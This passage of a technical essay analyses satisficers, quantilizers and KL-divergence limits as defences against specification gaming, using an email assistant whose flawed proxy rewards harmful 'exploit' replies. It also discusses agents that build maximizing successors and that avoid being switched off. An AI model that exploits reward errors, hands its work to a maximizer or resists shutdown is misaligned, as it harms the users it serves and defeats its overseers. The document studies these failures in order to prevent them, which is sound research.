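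Suppose the email assistant uses its original proxy, with a penalty of 0.2 for each nat it moves away from its base distribution, which is the same as λ = 5 in Goldilocks' Law. Its average score after the penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.79, but the true value of its replies falls to −3.8.

Adding a penalty for the computation each draft uses doesn't repair the objective either. With the original proxy and a penalty of 0.01 per draft, the assistant maximises its objective by reading ten drafts and sending the highest-scoring one. It sends an exploit about 1% of the time, and its replies are worth 0.80 on average before the penalty. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the penalty falls to 0.0001 per draft, and the number of drafts that maximises the objective rises to about 2,300. The assistant then sends an exploit 90% of the time, and its average reply is worth −8.9.

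The assistant's reasoning about costs is still sound. High costs had kept it from finding the exploit, so a designer who wants it to stop at ten drafts even after prices fall has to make that limit part of the target.

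## Is "good enough" a clear and stable target?

Satisficing builds a stopping point into the target. Someone who takes the first good-enough flat also uses a lot of common sense about which flats to avoid, but a machine has only the threshold and whatever else its designers specify.

### Which acceptable option does a satisficer take?

Let g(x) be the score of option x, and t the threshold. A satisficer chooses some member of the set

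S(t) = { x : g(x) ≥ t }.

A satisficer is defined only as choosing an option that reaches a threshold. If a million options reach it, any of them will do, and if none does, the definition doesn't specify what to do. If the threshold is set as high as any option can reach, only the best option qualifies, or options if several tie, so the ideal target is a special case of satisficing.

Suppose the email assistant, using its original proxy, reads random drafts one at a time and sends the first that scores at least 0.9. One ordinary draft in ten passes, and so does every exploit. The chance of sending an exploit is therefore

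0.001 / (0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001) = 0.0099,

or about 1%. The ordinary drafts that pass are worth 0.95 on average, so the average reply is worth

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.84.

Other thresholds give very different results:

| Threshold | Drafts read on average | Chance of sending an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.85 |
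| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 9% | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 50% | −4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 100% | −10 |

A higher threshold excludes more ordinary drafts but no exploits. At 1.5 only exploits pass, and the assistant keeps reading until it finds one.

These figures depend on the random order as much as on the threshold. Suppose a second assistant's search finds the highest-scoring drafts first. With a threshold of 0.9, it sends an exploit every time, so its replies are worth −10 instead of 0.84. Both assistants follow the rule exactly, so a designer who wants the first assistant has to specify where the drafts come from and what order it reads them in.

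Designers also have to set the threshold without knowing what is achievable. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. The rule gives each option the value

share of past choices × (average reward so far − threshold)

and picks the highest. Once an option has beaten the threshold, the rule tends to stay with it. If none has, every value is negative, and the rule favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose that one option pays 0.7 on average and another pays 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, only the better option qualifies, so satisficing amounts to optimizing. With a threshold of 0.8, neither qualifies, and the rule goes on choosing the worse option about a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × (−0.3) equals 0.75 × (−0.1). In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues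 reduced the losses by adjusting the threshold in light of the evidence. The same remedy would help an email assistant with a threshold of 1.5, but only if it gave up before it found its first exploit.

### What has to be good enough?

Most actions have uncertain results, so designers must also decide which quantity has to reach the threshold. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, uses expected utility, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. His satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. One commenter pointed out that it would also accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The commenter suggested capping the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. The two definitions rate plans differently:

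| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | almost 0 |
| A million for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts all four plans. An agent that maximizes the capped number accepts only the first and the last. It rejects the absurd gamble, but because it is still maximizing a bounded utility, it has a reason to keep working whenever success is uncertain. Suppose that each paperclip has a 1% chance of being defective, and the agent wants at least nine good ones. Making nine succeeds 91% of the time, making ten 99.6%, and making twelve 99.9995%. Every extra paperclip helps a little, and so does rechecking the finished ones. Armstrong imagines such an agent obsessively counting what it has already made.

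Another critic argued that everything an agent cares about belongs in its utility function, including its satisfaction with nine paperclips. On this view, Armstrong had described a maximizer and then imposed a limit that it had no reason to respect. Armstrong and the critic eventually agreed that they were arguing about words. Agents with a capped utility are already maximizers, and agents with a threshold on expected utility tend to become maximizers.

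### Would a satisficer remain one?

Armstrong's main argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Unless others penalize maximizers, therefore,

expected utility if the agent is a maximizer ≥ expected utility if it is a satisficer.

A satisficer that has found a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could carry out the plan or turn itself into a maximizer, which would do at least as well. Rewriting itself might be easier. Similarly, if the email assistant's designers ask only for an average proxy score of 0.9, it could hand the work to a program that always returns the highest-scoring draft. That program's replies would have a proxy score of 2 but would be worth −10.

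In one case, described by the commenter BruceyB, rewriting is the only way to succeed. Sally is a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. She therefore expects

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5,

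which is too few. As a maximizer she would wait for the ten, and expect exactly nine. Another commenter replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy before the show and stick to it. Armstrong accepted this, but noted that she would then already be acting like a maximizer. The resemblance holds only when the target is hard to reach. If several strategies reach it, she can still choose among them by whatever rule she had before.

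Armstrong's argument shows only that an agent wouldn't object to becoming a maximizer when staying a satisficer is good enough, not that it would want to become one. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in *Reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is stable in its goal because it builds only other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer. It could cause trouble without changing its own code by building a maximizing helper that carries on after the target has been met.

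A natural fix is to require that expected utility never fall below the threshold later. Armstrong tried this and found that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expectation can't fall if no new information arrives.

In 2015 he concluded that the conversion to a maximizer was a symptom of a more basic problem, which is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop. It could also write an enormous Harry Potter story first, or send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. The threshold doesn't define the minimal behaviour people expect from the agent, so designers have to specify it separately.

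### Does a satisficer seek power?

A satisficer that never rewrites itself may still resist being switched off. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments the agent can observe fully, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps its options open. Real agents rarely see everything or act optimally, so in 2022 Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition that leads to the same tendency.

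Their simplest example, based on the game Pac-Man, has three possible outcomes. Suppose that going left leads to one of them and going right leaves a choice between the other two. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. A maximizer goes right in the four cases where the 10 is on the right. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3, choosing at random if several outcomes qualify, always goes right in the two cases where the 0 is on the left. In the other four, there is one acceptable outcome on each side, so it goes right half the time. Averaged over the six cases, the satisficer goes right two thirds of the time, as do the maximizer and an agent that seeks the worst outcome.

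Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if rearranging the values in its goal can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. They prove that if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, then for any starting goal, the rearrangements that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to 1. The result covers every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, including one that draws a few outcomes at random and picks the best.

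This matters for power because an agent can usually reach more outcomes while it is running. Say being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves 500 others available. A satisficer that picks at random from the acceptable outcomes will then choose to be switched off 1 time in 501, averaged over all rearrangements of its goal. Lowering the threshold doesn't change this average.

However, designers don't choose goals by shuffling values at random. The theorem counts the goals that would favour staying on, but it doesn't show that people are likely to choose one of them, or that the agent would do much harm to avoid being switched off. It also doesn't cover a procedure that considers where an option came from. If the email assistant considers only drafts that its staff would write, and none of them would write one that interferes with the off switch, the assistant can't choose such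 a draft however its designers rearrange the scores. Accepting less than the maximum doesn't by itself prevent that choice.

### Can less than the best be right?

A satisficer's threshold gives it no reason to prefer a lower score to a higher one, so it has no objection to a maximizer. Moral philosophers have debated whether an agent could have such a reason. Simon's satisficers have an obvious one, since searching further takes time. Michael Slote defended a more radical view in 1984. He argued that someone may choose a worse option even if they gain nothing by it, and that an act can be right as long as its consequences are good enough.

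According to Tucker, philosophers broadly agree on the more modest claim that someone who doesn't know all the options may take the best one they know of, provided it is good enough. Tucker cites Philip Pettit's 1984 paper among the sources for this. The claim permits a choice that turns out not to have been the best, but it doesn't permit rejecting a known better option for no reason.

"Good enough" can also mean an absolute or a comparative standard in this debate. An absolute standard allows a donor to stop giving once everyone has a decent life, while a comparative standard allows a donor to stop after doing, say, 80% of the possible good, even if people are still starving. The absolute standard is much easier to defend and is closer to a fixed threshold on a score.

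Critics object that satisficing permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose saving eight of ten trapped miners counts as good enough. Satisficing would then permit a bystander to lock a door to stop a rescuer from reaching the last two. Some defenders reply that people may do less than the best only when the best would demand too much of them. One version limits the effort that morality can require, but requires people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. This rules out locking the door. But it also implies that anyone who goes beyond the call of duty must do so as efficiently as possible, which is stricter than most people's moral judgments.

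The case for satisficing is stronger when no best option exists. If someone can choose any level of well-being, and there is always a higher one, every choice is worse than some other. Many philosophers think it is still rational to pick some very high level. A threshold remains well defined in this case.

An email assistant has no comfort to sacrifice, so the defence based on effort doesn't apply to it. Its designers have a different reason to accept less than the maximum, which is that the score may be wrong. The philosophers mostly discuss cases where the value of each option is known. With the original proxy, every score above 1 comes from an exploit, so the designers have good reason to avoid the highest scores. A plain threshold of 0.9 doesn't do this, because it accepts a score of 2 as well as a score of 0.95. Accepting only scores between 0.9 and 1 would exclude every exploit and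 make the average reply worth 0.95. But to set that ceiling, the designers would have to know that honest scores stop at 1, and the ceiling wouldn't exclude an exploit that scored 0.95.

### Keeping a total inside a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose targets can have both a floor and a ceiling. Designers choose one or more quantities to measure, then specify an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the quantities' expected totals. A shopping agent's aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent doesn't combine the quantities into a single score or try to maximize any of them.

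The agent needs a model of its environment to work out which totals it can still reach after each action. Suppose a machine has two hours to make paperclips and an aspiration of nine to ten. In each hour it can rest and make none, work normally and make four, or work fast and make eight. Resting in the first hour would leave totals of 0 to 8 within reach, working normally 4 to 12, and working fast 8 to 16. If the machine works normally, nine to ten remains possible. It subtracts the four paperclips it has made and takes an aspiration of five to six into the second hour.

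No single action produces five or six paperclips, so the machine chooses at random between two actions. If it prefers to work normally, it does so as often as the aspiration allows, which is 75% of the time, and works fast otherwise:

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

The expected total is then nine, as required, but the actual total is either eight or twelve, neither of which is between nine and ten. The guarantee applies only to the average. Dima and colleagues suggest that agents could favour actions that make the total less variable, but this can't always eliminate the variation.

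With several quantities, the reachable totals form a complicated shape. The algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle when there are two quantities, whose corners are the expected totals of a few reference policies. After each step, the algorithm moves the aspiration, and shrinks it if needed, so that it stays inside the simpler shape and the agent can still meet it. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any aspiration that overlaps the initial simpler shape, as long as the model is correct, the number of situations is finite and no situation can recur.

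Several actions often fit the aspiration, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion is to avoid situations where the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. Another is to stay close, in KL divergence, to a default policy learned by watching people do similar tasks. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problem they want to avoid. Their agent instead chooses at random, giving safer actions a higher probability. They consider randomness a modest protection, because a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

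The ceiling answers part of Armstrong's 2011 argument. If the machine handed its work to a paperclip maximizer, it would end up with sixteen paperclips, which is outside the aspiration. But the aspiration still allows the machine to turn everything else into cream cheese, unless its measured quantities or safety criteria discourage this.

A ceiling on an average doesn't exclude exploits either. Suppose the email assistant's aspiration is an expected proxy score between 0.9 and 1. It could meet this by sending an exploit that scores 2 in 45% of cases and a worthless draft that scores 0 in the rest, since 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. Its replies would then be worth −4.5 on average. Dima and colleagues also allow aspirations about the probability of an event, so the designers could require that no more than one reply in 10,000 score above 1, but they would first have to know that such scores are suspicious.

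### Thresholds in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to large language models with a method called SITAlign. The method maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, to reach set levels. It runs while the model generates text, so engineers can change the thresholds without retraining the model.

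A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates the rewards that the finished text would earn after each one. It then gives each token a probability proportional to

original probability × exp( (helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β ).

Here β sets the penalty for departing from the original model, as in Ortega and Braun's formula, and λ controls how much harmlessness counts. If the text's expected harmlessness already meets the threshold, the ideal λ is zero and the method optimises for helpfulness alone. Otherwise λ rises until expected harmlessness reaches the threshold. Calculating λ exactly would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

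To check whether a threshold made sense, the paper sorted responses by the harmlessness score that a reward model gave them, from −36 to 0. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that served as the judge, rated over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or more as harmless. The paper concluded that passing a threshold such as −12 is enough, although the judge did not rate up to one in ten of the responses that passed it as harmless.

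They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. In each test, they set the threshold so that responses would match or beat the original model's on the secondary quality half the time. GPT-4 judged whether each method's answers were at least as helpful as the original model's. SITAlign's rate was 22.3% higher than the rival method's when the secondary quality was harmlessness, and about 10% higher when it was humour. The rival method did better on the secondary qualities, as one would expect, since it keeps optimizing them past the threshold. When they raised SITAlign's threshold, the secondary quality improved and then levelled off, while helpfulness declined.

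These results show that a threshold can stop a method from improving one quality too much at the expense of another. But SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, so it can still choose a response that exploits errors in the helpfulness score, as long as expected harmlessness stays above the threshold. The main experiments also keep the number of candidate tokens at ten, so they don't show what happens when the search considers more. The paper's impact statement lists a lower risk of overoptimization as a benefit of the method, but its conclusion leaves whether satisficing reduces overoptimization to future research.

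## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A threshold specifies how well an option has to score, but not how far a search may go to find it. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, that limits the search. It draws from a trusted source of options, such as the things a person might do, and caps each option's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the source. This limits expected harm even if nobody knows which options are harmful.

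### The definition and the bound

Let p₀(x) be the probability of option x under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random with probability proportional to p₀(x). If an option straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. For example, suppose there are five drafts, each with a base probability of 0.2, and q is 0.3. All of the highest-scoring draft's probability counts, but only half of the second's, so the quantilizer picks the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

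To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides them by q. An option at the cut-off gets less than its full base probability divided by q, and options below it get nothing. If p(x) is the quantilizer's probability of picking x, then for every option

p(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

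Σ p(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p₀(x)c(x).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, as MIRI noted when it announced the paper. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is, so designers don't have to find or even imagine the exploits.

The email assistant's original proxy overrates an exploit by 12 points and scores everything else correctly. If we count the overrating as the cost, a random draft has an expected cost of 0.001 × 12 = 0.012. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the top tenth of drafts, which contains every exploit and the ordinary drafts that score above about 0.90. These are almost exactly the drafts that passed the satisficer's threshold of 0.9, so again an exploit goes out 1% of the time and the average reply is worth 0.84.

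The bound gives the same answer. The average score is 0.96 and the expected cost is at most 10 × 0.012 = 0.12, which leaves at least 0.84. The bound is exact here because the exploits are as common as the rule permits. Other values of q give:

| q | Chance of sending an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.7% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.84 |
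| 0.05 | 2% | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −10 |

A quantilizer's designers choose how much extra risk to accept, and that choice determines the cut-off score. They don't have to know which scores are realistic, as the satisficer's designers did when only exploits met a threshold of 1.5.

MIRI points out that a quantilizer need not be as likely as a satisficer to hand its work to a maximizer. If the staff would hand a job to a maximizer once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer whose base distribution is the staff's behaviour will do so at most once in 100,000 times. This protection depends on such handovers being rare in the base distribution.

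### Why this policy and not another?

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best policy that meets a particular safety requirement. For every non-negative cost function, the policy's expected cost must be at most 1/q times that of the trusted base distribution.

To see why, suppose a policy makes one option more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. A cost that falls entirely on that option would then break the requirement. So every acceptable policy must keep every option within the ratio 1/q, and any policy that does so is acceptable, by the proof above. Among these policies, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score, because it gives the highest-scoring option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

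A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which engineers already use when they train chatbots. The commenter thinks the theorem matters when designers can identify a policy they know is safe but know only that the cost is never negative. Designers who know more can do better, as the email assistant's designers would if they knew to reject every score above 1.

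Jeremy Gillen developed a version that can use some of this extra knowledge, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). His agent has a probability distribution over how good each plan is, and a measured limit on how wrong that distribution tends to be for plans from the base. It looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value. If the limit applies to the average distance between estimated and true value, that policy is always a quantilizer. If it applies to how improbable the true values are under the agent's distribution, the policy sometimes leaves out the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. The email assistant would leave out the exploits only if it gave them a wide range of possible values.

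### A cap on ratios or a cap on KL divergence?

Engineers usually limit KL divergence instead of the largest ratio p(x)/p₀(x). KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the options the policy picks, so it can stay small even when the ratio for one option is very large.

Suppose a KL cap of 1.40 nats, which is about how far sending the best of ten drafts moves the email assistant from its base distribution. If the assistant sends exploits with probability r and otherwise sends ordinary drafts in their old proportions, its divergence is

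r log(r/0.001) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/0.999).

The KL divergence reaches 1.40 nats when r is about 0.29, so a KL cap at that level permits exploits in about 29% of replies, 290 times the base rate. A tenfold cap on probability ratios permits them in only 1%. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the base, and a KL cap at that level would permit exploits in 43% of replies.

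An assistant that maximizes its average score under a KL cap of 1.40 nats uses most of this freedom. The highest-scoring policy under such a cap follows the exponential formula from Ortega and Braun's work, which here gives exploits a probability of 22% and makes the average reply worth −1.6. Maximizing the same flawed score under a tenfold cap on probability ratios makes the average reply worth 0.84.

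*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* puts both limits in a single family. For α above 0 and different from 1, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(p‖p₀) = 1/(α − 1) × log of the average of (p(x)/p₀(x))^(α−1),

where the average is over options drawn from p. As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As α grows without limit, the largest ratio dominates the average and the result approaches that ratio's logarithm. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the divergence follows the exponential formula at one end of this range and becomes a quantilizer at the other.

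The 0.1-quantilizer has a Rényi divergence from the base of 2.30 nats at every order, because everything it might pick is ten times as likely as under the base. The policy that sends exploits 29% of the time has a divergence of 1.40 nats at order 1, which is the KL divergence, but 5.7 nats (log 290) at order infinity. An engineer who tracks only KL divergence would conclude that this policy is closer to the base than the quantilizer is.

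Other distances can be worse than KL divergence. *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability a policy moves from some options to others. If this distance is limited to 0.1, the email assistant could still move a tenth of its probability to exploits and leave everything else almost unchanged. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any option that has zero probability under the base distribution.

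### Errors with heavy tails

An exploit can be overrated by far more than 12 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL limit can guarantee when errors have no maximum. The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The guarantee depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

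Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base distribution is arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction assigns probability c/t to outcomes that score above t. These outcomes add at least about c to the average score, and the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

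For instance, suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. Scores above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by 15 and has a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by 15, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the distribution were light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) instead, each policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

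A cap on probability ratios prevents this. The top tenth of the heavy-tailed distribution starts at a score of about 2.2 and averages 3.2, so a policy that makes no option more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does can average at most 3.2. More generally, if the proxy never underrates an option and its average error under the base distribution is finite, the quantilizer's average error is at most 1/q times that average.

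The theorem also applies to language models, because a model generates text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the base model can get an enormous reward while its true value stays near the base model's. The main harm is that all the apparent improvement is false.

A quantilizer with a very small q can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also studied drawing options from the base distribution and keeping only those that score above some level t, which is how a quantilizer picks. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value returns to the base average as t rises, because a huge score nearly always comes from a huge error on an option of ordinary quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently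 light and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as t rises.

Independence matters a great deal here. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about options worth more than 1 or less than −1, while for those in between, its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because their large errors are more common than outstanding options. So as the required score rises, the average true value doesn't grow without limit. It approaches 1, because options worth just under 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly say that it falls to 0.

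To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers examined a small one and a medium-sized one. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They then searched automatically for strings that score highly on the Starling 7B-alpha reward model. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Picking high-scoring texts that Llama already writes would gain far more at the same distance.

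This is reassuring about heavy tails, but it doesn't explain why true value eventually falls in experiments with reward models. If errors were light-tailed and independent, more optimization should keep improving true value. Kwa and colleagues think the fall is probably because the errors aren't independent, so whatever earns a falsely high score also tends to make the output worse. In the extreme case of the email assistant, errors can't exceed 12, so they have no heavy tail, but the largest are all on its worst drafts.

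They also note that their low-divergence policies are not the only ones with high scores, so training may not find them. Bounding the reward rules out such policies, but it can create a new error. A stock-trading agent whose reward stops counting profits and losses beyond a certain size has no reason to avoid a colossal loss.

### Long tasks and rare solutions

A quantilizer that makes many separate choices can lose its guarantee. Suppose an assistant writes a message in ten parts and picks each part from the top tenth of the base distribution. Each part can become ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the complete message can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The assistant could then send a message every time that staff would write only once in ten billion times. If it instead quantilizes over complete messages with q = 0.1, it sends that message at most once in a billion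 times.

Repeated choices are less of a problem when their harms simply add up. If the assistant answers ten separate emails, and an exploit in one doesn't make the others worse, the expected number of exploits rises from 0.01 to 0.1, still a factor of ten. The danger is harm that depends on a combination of choices that each look ordinary. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

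Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to agents that move through a finite set of situations, assuming that the hidden costs of those situations add up over time. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty on the largest ratio between how often it visits a situation and how often a trusted policy would. Kosoy proved that finding such a policy takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing. Gillen suggests a different approach for costs that depend on combinations, in which an agent can still choose its actions one at a time, as long as the choices together reproduce the right distribution over whole plans.

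A quantilizer is most useful for tasks that people already do well now and then, and of little use for finding solutions they would almost never produce. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. A model trained to imitate how people fill in the grid almost never produces a correct solution. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer based on it solves at most one puzzle in 100,000. To solve half of them, the quantilizer needs a q of two in a million, which allows an expected cost up to 500,000 times that of the base distribution.

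### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

Taylor's bound requires a cost that is never negative, so the proxy may overrate options but must not underrate them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without this assumption. He splits true value into the proxy score and a *hidden reward*, which can be positive or negative. He assumes that the people demonstrating the task don't do too badly on what the proxy omits, so that the average hidden reward under the base distribution is at least −k. If no option has a hidden reward above c, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

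average score − k/q − (1/q − 1) × c.

The last term is new. Suppose that 90% of the staff's replies each have an unmeasured benefit of 1, because they teach customers to fix the problem themselves, and the other 10% each do unmeasured harm of 9. The average hidden reward is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the staff do no net harm and k is 0. If the harmful tenth has the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer sends only those replies, without the helpful ones that offset their harm, and its hidden reward is −9. The formula gives the same loss, since (10 − 1) × 1 = 9.

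Carey then compares quantilizing with copying the base distribution and with maximizing the score. Which has the best guarantee depends on how far the hidden reward can go in each direction:

| Hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be very bad, but never better than some limit | A quantilizer, for some q |
| Can be very good, but never worse than some limit | Copying or maximizing, depending on the numbers |
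| No limit in either direction | Copying |

The email assistant belongs in the first row because its proxy never underrates a draft. The assistant can also always copy the staff, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1 does. Copying is the best option if the scores are so similar that selecting high ones gains little.

Carey shows that maximizing a weighted sum of the score and a reward for resembling the demonstrations does not guarantee the same protection, and that the result can be arbitrarily bad. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action, and if there are very many possible actions, the demonstrators will hardly ever have taken that one. The action may then be far worse than its score suggests, with little effect on the demonstrators' average.

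In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey places an AI with a broad, independent task in the last row of the table, where only copying people is safe, because such an AI could affect the whole future for better or worse. This matches MIRI's admission that quantilizers also behave poorly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very good or very bad results. For narrower tasks, Carey thinks quantilizing might work if doing somewhat better than a person is enough, the score and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and the AI doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer. He left it to experiments to show whether important tasks meet these conditions.

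### Quantilizers in three games

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey nevertheless built approximate quantilizers for three simple computer games, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the designer wants a high score achieved without a particular trick, but the proxy counts only the score.

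| Game | Recorded human attempts | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, q. He used values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01 and trained five networks for each value. He compared them with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

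The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximizers in all three games, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger values of q were about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey reports in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but his results fully support this only for the comparison with the maximizers.

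The theory didn't predict where quantilizing would help. The method did best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball had a guarantee, because its hidden reward is a penalty for the trick and can never be positive. The amount of data may be part of why the method did better in Hopper, since the top 1% contained about 38 attempts there but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey also points out that his agents saw only samples from the base distribution and imitated the selected ones imperfectly. Such agents can do things that the people never did, and the ratio cap then no longer applies.

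### When the base distribution is an imitation

A quantilizer needs a safe base distribution, because at q = 0.1 it can be certain to choose a harmful option that makes up a tenth of the base. Human behaviour may be safe enough for many tasks, but engineers rarely have direct access to everything a person might do, so they train a model to predict people and use that model as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a limit on KL divergence from the base can then stop working, no matter how trustworthy the people were.

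Part of the problem is that a person and an agent can both have a small KL divergence from the same model while the agent's divergence from the person is large. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and a model of that person gives pressing it a 1% chance. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has no divergence from the model, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Training a predictor ensures only that the person's divergence from the model is small, which is the wrong direction for keeping the agent close to the person.

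The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that weights every program by its length, like the one based on the Solomonoff prior. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is a longer one that adds an instruction to start maximizing reward after some event that has never happened, such as the first email in a new language. The longer program has made exactly the same predictions so far, so the evidence doesn't favour the original over it. If the extra instruction is Δ bits long, the predictor must give the longer program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

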